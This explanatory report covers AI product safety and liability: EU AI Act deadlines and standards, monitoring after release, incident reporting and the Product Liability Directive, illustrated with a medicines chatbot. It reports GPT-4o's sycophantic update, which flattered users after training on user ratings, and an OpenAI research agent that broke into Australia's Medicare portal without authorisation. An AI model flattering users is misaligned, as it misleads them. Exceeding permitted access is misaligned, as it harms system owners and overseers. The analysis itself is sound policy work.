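The amendments also help providers that build on another company's model, as the medicines chatbot's provider probably does. The two companies must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Without that help, the provider could hardly explain why the chatbot fails on certain questions.

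Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements and adds the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. For most uses on the Act's own list of high-risk areas, the provider assesses its own system, though many people will assume that an independent inspector has approved it. On that list, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside body. Products that already require outside inspection under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, generally continue to have it, and the inspection then covers the AI requirements too. If an outside body was involved, a number after the CE mark identifies it, so shoppers could in principle tell an inspected system from a self-assessed one, but few are likely to know this.

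The EU AI Act treats the parts of this value separately. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and security, and safety is mainly covered in Article 9. Trustworthiness appears in the Act's aims, which include the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI".

### Which chatbots the Act misses

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit scoring or pricing health insurance. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, mentions uses in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Or the system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside inspection under laws listed in the first annex, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

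Most consumer chatbots fit neither description. A general assistant that answers questions about headaches, leases and family quarrels is not high-risk under the Act, and neither is the shopping assistant on commission. Irigoyen and colleagues place chatbots in the "limited risk" tier, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Enforcement of the transparency rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the underlying general-purpose models have other duties, but they don't have to check what a pharmacy's chatbot says about ibuprofen.

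The medicines chatbot is a borderline case that depends mainly on its stated purpose. If it only helps customers find the right page of a leaflet, it is probably not a medical device. If its provider intends it to tell individual customers which drugs they can safely take together, it may well be one. It would then usually need outside inspection, which would make it high-risk. A provider therefore has a reason to describe its product as "general information". This doesn't always work, because under EU medical device law a product's advertising also helps determine its purpose. A chain that advertises "AI you can trust with your medicines" might have trouble arguing that its chatbot was not intended to give advice.

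The 2026 amendments narrow the class slightly. AI that a product uses only for convenience or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A chatbot that explains a medical device's settings would usually be exempt, but not if a wrong answer could lead a patient to set the wrong dose. The Commission's guidelines on this distinction were still a draft in June 2026, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox.

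### New dates and late standards

As of December 2026, no provider has had to comply with Articles 9, 15 and 17. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first deadline, postponed these requirements.

| Type of system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in the Act's own list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by other EU laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

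A system already on sale when the requirements begin to apply to it is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design. If the medicines chatbot counts as a medical device, a provider that launches it in July 2028 could keep selling it unchanged under this exemption. Chatbots rarely stay unchanged for long, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

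The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The two responsible bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025.

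In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the preceding consultation had gone well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the standard's next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), so the first version could come out with known faults. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

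So far there is one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went out for consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. Providers therefore have an approved standard for organising their work, but none for managing a system's risks or deciding whether it is accurate or secure enough.

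### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of an AI system's risks, and that this is too simple a view of trust. They reviewed research on trust in public institutions' use of AI and concluded that the Act may well fail to produce the trust it is meant to produce, and that people could still trust AI systems too much or too little.

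The medicines chatbot shows why the two ideas differ. Suppose its provider judges that three dangerous answers a year are acceptable, given how many customers the chatbot helps. Customers on warfarin bear nearly all of this risk, while those with hay fever get much of the benefit. Someone on warfarin could accept the provider's figures and still reasonably decide not to trust the chatbot. The company that judges what is acceptable also profits from the product, and in many cases nobody outside the company reviews its judgement.

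The best reply is that a law has to require something an inspector can check. An inspector can check whether a provider listed the hazards, set a threshold and met it, but can't measure whether a system deserves each customer's trust. No useful product is free of risk, and people reasonably trust medicines and lifts under similar rules. Besides low risk, the Act requires human oversight and clear information for users. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses how to match such controls to the risks in different situations.

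This is a good defence of the requirements, but not of the word "trustworthy". It is sensible for a regulator to check whether risks are acceptable, and Laux and his colleagues' argument is no reason to stop, but it is a reason to describe the result modestly. A CE mark on the chatbot would mean that its provider had declared the remaining risk acceptable. Customers deciding whether to rely on the chatbot for a question about warfarin would need to know its error rate for such questions and have some idea of who had measured it.

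### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented failure of a release process. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it released it.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several reward signals, and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

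An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the correction scores higher, 0.84 to 0.72. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72. The correction still leads by 0.2 on the main signal, but that signal's weight has fallen from 90% to 70%.

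The tests before release gave little warning. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress.

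Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it. It now says that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

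OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with behaviour, including false statements, deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release. It promised to act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions even when user tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

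These changes address the right weakness. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the release check was likely to miss faults that training had encouraged. The pharmacy chain would make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot on star ratings and then released whichever version got the most stars. But the new rules, as published, don't specify how much sycophancy or how many uneasy testers should stop a release, so a manager in a hurry still has plenty of discretion to go ahead.

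The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would probably not have applied to this update even if they had been in force, because ChatGPT is a general assistant. Under the Act, the rules that apply to a system depend largely on the provider's stated intended use. OpenAI said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and its testing had not kept up with that change.

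### Do such processes improve products?

There is surprisingly little direct evidence about how the commitments become requirements. Irigoyen and colleagues reviewed methods for assessing AI risks and found that they often remain theoretical or specific to one field, and haven't been thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisation. Kuwajima and Ishikawa cite a survey in which more than 40% of participants said that existing approaches to quality assurance don't work for machine-learning systems. That was in 2019, and the methods have improved since, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a process from ordinary software engineering will transfer.

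In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI released a bad update despite several layers of testing, but its process also included monitoring after release, which caught the problem within days. It is hard to judge from outside whether the revised rules have reduced sycophancy. The later OpenAI model that Naveed and Fain tested still agreed with users most of the time by default. Without the same test on the earlier models, we can't tell whether sycophancy rose or fell, but the result shows that a company can adopt a rule about sycophancy and still have a model that shows a good deal of it.

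There is better evidence on checklists in medicine. In a 2009 study in eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgical teams began using a safety checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant fall in deaths or complications after they adopted such checklists. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, but it is also easy to tick a box without doing the work. AI providers could do the same with a list of questions about robustness.

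On this evidence, the most useful parts of a process are probably those that can change what a provider releases, such as a threshold set in advance and a person who can block a release. It's less clear that documentation helps by itself, although investigators will want it after an accident.

The AI Act could eventually provide a better test. From December 2027, researchers could compare the error rates of new credit-scoring systems, which must meet the requirements, with those of older systems that are exempt because their design hasn't changed. This comparison could make the Act look more effective than it is, because newer systems may be better anyway and some providers may rush their weaker products to market before the deadline.

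## What do the commitments require after release?

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the problem became obvious within days of release. Better tests would have helped, but even a provider with excellent tests has to monitor its system after release, take complaints, report serious incidents, correct faults and tell the people affected. If it can't correct a fault, it has to go back to an earlier version or withdraw the product.

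### Why testing before release is not enough

Suppose a general assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in 1 million questions. By the rule of three, testers would need to ask about 3 million independent questions without getting a dangerous answer to show that the rate is that low. If people then asked the assistant 100 million questions a day, it would still give about 100 dangerous answers a day. A medicines chatbot with the same failure rate, answering 400 questions a day, would give one about every seven years.

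Scale also affects who can notice a fault. If a provider supplies this chatbot to 1,000 pharmacy chains of the same size, together they will get a dangerous answer every two and a half days. Each chain will see one every seven years and may reasonably put it down to bad luck. Only someone who collects reports from all the chains can see a pattern.

A system can also get worse even if nobody changes it. If a manufacturer adds a warning to a leaflet, an answer that used to be right can become wrong. A new group of customers might ask questions that the testers never thought of, or somebody might invent a new attack after the tests. Most systems also change because their providers update them. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, from the preamble to the AI Act, adds the case of systems that keep learning after release.

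### What the duties involve

The AI Act's monitoring rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, so most consumer chatbots fall outside them. They are still the most detailed official account of what a provider should do after release. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or elsewhere, and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

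The word "actively" matters because waiting for problems to appear is slow. Suppose an update makes the medicines chatbot give a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions about blood thinners. The pharmacy chain gets eight such questions a day, so it takes 37 days to reach a 95% chance that the chatbot has given even one dangerous answer. If pharmacists read only a tenth of the answers, they need more than a year to have the same chance of seeing one. The chain could instead test the new version with 299 saved questions on the day of the update and have the same chance of finding the fault. It should still read real conversations, because saved questions won't cover new topics that customers have started to ask about.

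Article 72 doesn't specifically require a complaints channel. Complaints are an obvious source of data, but a very incomplete one. If only 2% of people who get a dangerous answer complain, 100 dangerous answers produce two complaints. A complaint is most useful when it reaches someone who can look up the conversation and judge the answer, which a star rating doesn't allow.

Some failures have to go to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* also gives outer limits,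 which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents

A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. If its investigation would alter the system in a way that might hide the cause, it must inform the authorities first. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The law firm Latham & Watkins says these may include a product recall.

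The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of these reports. The definition serves accountability better. If the chatbot tells a customer on warfarin to take ibuprofen, but the customer has none at home and doesn't take it, nobody is harmed and there is probably nothing to report. An authority that wanted early warning would still want to know about that answer, because another customer might follow the same advice.

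If the medicines chatbot counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider would report a customer's bleed under medical device law, which has its own deadlines.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. In the Act, withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new buyers, so withdrawing the chatbot would stop other chains from signing up. A recall takes a system back from those who already have it or puts it out of service, so the chatbot would be switched off on the websites that already use it.

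A software provider can also roll back an update by restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. This is only possible if the provider has kept the old version, and sometimes it's a bad idea, because the update that made the answers worse may also have closed a security hole. In that case, it might be better for the provider to turn off only the answers about drug interactions and refer those questions to a pharmacist.

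These rules are weakest on notifying the people affected. Providers must tell distributors, deployers and authorities about a fault, but none of these articles requires anyone to tell a customer who has already followed bad advice. EU data protection law does require a company to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk. A provider that has promised its customers safety should tell them about faults anyway, because someone who learns that advice about medication was wrong can stop taking the tablets.

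### How provider and deployer divide the work

The provider knows how the system works, and the deployer sees what happens to customers. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance from all sources | Monitors its own use and passes on relevant information |
| Records | Writes a monitoring plan | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
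| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| A new risk | Investigates and informs the authorities | Informs the provider and the authority, and suspends use |
| A serious incident | Reports it on time and corrects the fault | Tells the provider at once, then the authority |

A deployer that can't reach the provider must make the report itself. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties, so the pharmacy chain can't rewrite the chatbot's instructions and then blame the provider for the result.

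The arrangement depends on people passing on information quickly. Suppose a customer's daughter tells the shop on Monday that her father is in hospital, the shop tells head office on Thursday, and head office looks for the provider's address the following week. Each may have acted reasonably, but other customers on warfarin have been getting the same answer in the meantime. The chain and the provider should therefore agree on a named contact and a response time before release. They may also want to keep logs for longer than six months, since otherwise nobody may be able to check what the chatbot told a customer who complains in the seventh month.

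The amending regulation postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, along with Articles 20 and 26, but not Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2026. Since Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, they probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but under the amendments it will publish a voluntary one by September 2027. Providers can then fit their monitoring to their own organisation, though outsiders will find it harder to compare monitoring across providers.

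### When an update makes a new system

An assessment before release covers the system as it was when it was tested. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) examines when an updated system still counts as the one the provider assessed. Under the AI Act, this depends on whether the system has undergone a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system changed in this way is legally new and needs a new assessment.

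Rewording the medicines chatbot's greeting leaves it the same system, while adding children's doses changes its purpose and makes it a new one. Replacing the underlying language model is harder to classify. If the provider planned for this in the original assessment, and promised to release a new model only after it had passed the same tests, the chatbot may legally be the same system even though every learned number inside it has changed. This is fairly sensible, since customers care about the answers, but a provider could write a plan so broad that no change ever counts as unplanned.

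Ferrario describes a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease affects older patients most, so the hospital's patients no longer resemble those in the developers' data. For about a month, the provider retrains the system overnight and adds new fairness rules and a new kind of explanation. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless in conversations with patients' families.

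Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly in its setting, and the same overall level of performance on them. The hospital's system fails this test unless the provider had planned the changes, because the fairness rules and explanations altered the requirements. Ferrario's test has an advantage over the Act, which leaves the overall level of performance undefined.

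An overall level can hide the change that matters most. Suppose an update raises the chatbot's accuracy on hay fever from 95% to 99% and lowers it on drug interactions from 97% to 93%. If the two count equally, the level is 96% before and after, but the chatbot is much worse for a customer on warfarin. Taken literally, the test also treats an improved system as a new one, which would give providers a reason to leave faults alone unless they had planned the improvement.

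For most purposes, the more useful question is which evidence still holds. If the provider replaces the language model, the chatbot still can't leak records it has no access to, so that part of the security check stands. But it has to answer the 3,000 questions about blood thinners again. If the chain starts serving customers in Polish, the English results remain valid but show little about the Polish service.

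Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. Suppose three chains sell one provider's chatbot under different names, and one chain reports a dangerous answer. The authorities must decide whether the other two should act too. It is safer to assume that their chatbots have the same fault until tests show otherwise, because all three use the model that probably caused it.

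### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Where human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had 18. The 18 are crashes that the cars were involved in, whoever was at fault. The 100 is an estimate that depends on how well the company matched the roads and conditions and how it allowed for unreported crashes. Waymo also has an obvious interest in the result. But even if the estimate were twice the true number, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. It would have to be more than five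 times the true number for the difference to disappear.

The analysis is less conclusive about deaths. Crashes involving American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would result in only about three deaths on average, which is too few for a firm comparison.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one had no fix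 yet.

None of this contradicts the crash figures, which end in June. A car that drives into a closed road without hitting anyone would not appear in a count of injuries, even a longer one. If most of the 270 million miles were on city streets, the average would also be a poor guide to freeway safety. California was right not to wait for an injury, since a car that ignores a police roadblock has a fault that could easily kill someone.

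A passenger travelling across town should give most weight to the injury comparison, because it covers a great many miles and shows a large difference. They should then ask what the unfixed recall concerns and whether Waymo has restricted its cars until it is fixed. The number of recalls is much less informative, because a company that issues none may have no defects or may not have looked for any. The freeway incidents matter for city trips too, because city streets also have roadworks and police officers.

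The passenger's alternative also matters. The 82% figure is a good reason to choose Waymo over driving home tired, but it doesn't help someone choose between Waymo and the train.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

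OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards typical of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then went to the Medicare statistics portal, got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

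| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
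| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | About 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. That partly explains the first 54 days of delay, but it also shows that nobody was watching closely enough at the time. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company already knew that a government server had a security hole. It eventually wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for the last few days of delay.

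The AI Act's reporting deadlines wouldn't have applied to the internal OpenAI research agent that broke into an Australian server. If the Act's fifteen-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The limit runs from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so the 54 days before OpenAI became aware wouldn't have counted. A reporting deadline on its own therefore gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, and it has to come with a duty to monitor.

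The case also shows a gap in duties that apply only "after release". OpenAI had not released this agent to anyone, and Services Australia was not its customer, so a safety commitment that begins when a product goes on sale would not have covered the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", but described its direct implications as minor. His government announced plans for an AI safety regulator on 10 November, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

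The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Under one of them, a company would commit a crime if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

The full review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, covers both AI companies' reporting and how agencies pass on warnings. That is fair, since both were slow. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only recommends that officials consider deadlines for reporting. The government plans to legislate in 2027, and until then the review itself sets no new deadline for the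 next company in OpenAI's position.

### Publishing failures

The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Delaying a public announcement while a security hole is still open is reasonable, because the announcement could show other attackers where to look. That doesn't justify a delay in telling the affected organisation, which can't close the hole until it knows about it.

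Publishing a fault after fixing it will often reduce customers' trust in the provider, but those who lose confidence may have had too much. An honest notice about wrong answers on drug interactions could persuade people who had relied on every answer to take those questions to a pharmacist, which would leave them better off even if the chain's trust score fell.

Voluntary disclosure can also make careful companies look bad. A provider that publishes 100 incidents from 100 million uses has a better record than one that publishes five from a million, but the headline will be about the 100. A provider that publishes nothing may look best of all. Common rules on what counts as an incident would help, as long as companies also had to publish the number of uses and describe how they look for failures.

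Few customers will read even a good incident database, so the pharmacy chain could put a notice above the chatbot's question box. It could say that the chatbot gave some wrong answers about blood thinners between 3 and 9 March, and that anyone who asked about these drugs that week should ring the pharmacist.

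## What safety is a consumer entitled to expect in law?

Customers who ended up in hospital after following a chatbot's wrong answer about blood thinners will want compensation as well as a notice telling them to ring the pharmacist. Under EU product liability law, a court has to decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It doesn't matter whether these customers trusted the chatbot. Separate laws against deceptive claims cover what the company said about the product, and several US states are now using such laws against OpenAI.

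### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Both require manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. The new Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules until its provider substantially modifies it, because the modified version counts as a new product.

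Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 law covered software. The new one clearly does, even if the software is free. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) adds that this includes software people use over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. The pharmacy chain may also count as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the chatbot, and the supplier of the underlying language model may be liable as the maker of a component. An injured customer can claim the whole sum from any liable company and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

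Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the company presents the product
- how people will foreseeably use it, which includes some kinds of misuse
- any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
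- the needs of the people it is meant for

The legal standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. A customer who trusted the chatbot completely is therefore entitled to no more safety than one who doubted it and used it anyway.

A provider that designs a system to keep learning remains liable if the system learns to do something harmful. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if it came from software or updates under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A security hole can also make a product defective. If somebody exploits one to make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, the provider can't pay the customer less on the grounds that the attacker was also to blame.

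The Directive covers only some kinds of damage.

| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose makes a child ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| A customer develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, as personal injury |
| A faulty app deletes a customer's family photos | Yes, if they have no free way to recover them and lose money as a result |
| An attacker steals the record of who takes antidepressants | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
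| The shopping assistant sells someone the £9 tablets instead of the £3 ones | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The chatbot gives worse advice in Polish, but nobody is hurt | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

So the Directive mostly enforces the safety part of the combined value. A security weakness matters when it causes one of these kinds of damage. Unreliability alone isn't enough, because the preamble distinguishes safety from fitness for use. For example, a chatbot that keeps getting the opening hours wrong is a bad product but not an unsafe one.

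### A wrong dose

Suppose the leaflet for a children's medicine gives a dose of 5 ml for a three-year-old, and the chatbot tells a parent to give 50 ml. The child needs hospital treatment.

The provider's best argument is that its answer was information. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so the Directive doesn't apply to the content of media files or e-books. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with aching joints to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader's skin reacted badly. The Court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice did not concern the newspaper's own presentation or use.

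The parent can reply that a newspaper only prints words somebody has already written, whereas the chatbot produced the number by running a program. The preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". If the program misread the leaflet, or had no check on doses, the fault is in the software. This seems the better reading, because otherwise the maker of a program that calculates insulin doses could also call its output information. But no court has yet applied the new Directive, and a court could decide the other way.

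If the chatbot counts as the cause, its answer looks defective. The chain's terms may exclude children's doses, but parents will foreseeably ask about them, and people expect a pharmacy's adviser not to recommend ten times the dose on the leaflet. The provider might argue that the chatbot gets only one answer in 100,000 this badly wrong. A similar argument wouldn't help a bottling company whose bottle exploded in a customer's hand, however good its other bottles were. The comparison is imperfect because every customer uses the same chatbot, so there is no single bad copy. A court might therefore assess the chatbot's overall error rate, which would help the provider.

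The parent normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the parent presents a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, in a form that people can understand.
- The court presumes a defect if the provider doesn't comply, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
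- Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the parent only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works.

The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Breaches of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will be of little use to claimants until those requirements apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. But a tenfold overdose is about as close to an obvious malfunction as a chatbot can get. A claimant would find it much harder to show that a defect caused the harm if the chatbot had given the right dose but failed to ask about kidney disease.

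Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A pharmacy might delete its logs after six months, so the parent would be wise to take a screenshot.

The provider may also blame the parent for not reading the leaflet. A court can reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault. Here that person is the child, so the court would probably treat the parent's carelessness as a third party's, which doesn't reduce what the provider owes the child.

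### Most member states are late

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the Product Liability Directive into effect. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports their progress as of August. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

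People generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. If Spain hasn't put the Directive into national law by the deadline, a Spanish parent would have to rely on existing Spanish law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ. The Directive lets manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. Germany is keeping this defence for most products, while Finland is excluding it. The defence would be weak for a wrong dose, since developers have known for years that language models make up numbers. Reed Smith also found that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for easing the burden of proof, which the Directive may not allow.

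The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a good argument for liability in general, but the new Directive already covers such chargers. Separate rules would be more useful for harms it leaves out, such as discrimination.

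### Two American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts often apply this second test by comparing the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent.

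Suppose the provider could have added a program that checks every dose against the official leaflet. It would prevent two overdoses a year, each causing harm valued at £50,000 on average, so it would be worth spending up to £100,000 a year on it. The table shows when the chatbot would be defective without this check.

| Yearly cost of the check | People expect correct doses | People have learned to expect wrong ones |
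|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | Defective on both tests | Defective on risk-utility only |
| £300,000 | Defective on consumer expectations only | Defective on neither |

States use different tests. Florida's supreme court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in 2015. California allows both tests, but limits the expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Most people can judge a ladder's safety this way, but few could say how often a chatbot may reasonably get a drug interaction wrong.

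American courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that a chatbot isn't responsible when someone uses facts it supplied to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one. In May 2025, a federal judge in the same state had allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed over the design of its chatbot app, but not over the ideas the app expressed. The medicines chatbot would raise the same difficulty in America as in Europe, because the wrong dose it gives is both a result of its design and a piece of information.

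### If everyone learns to expect mistakes

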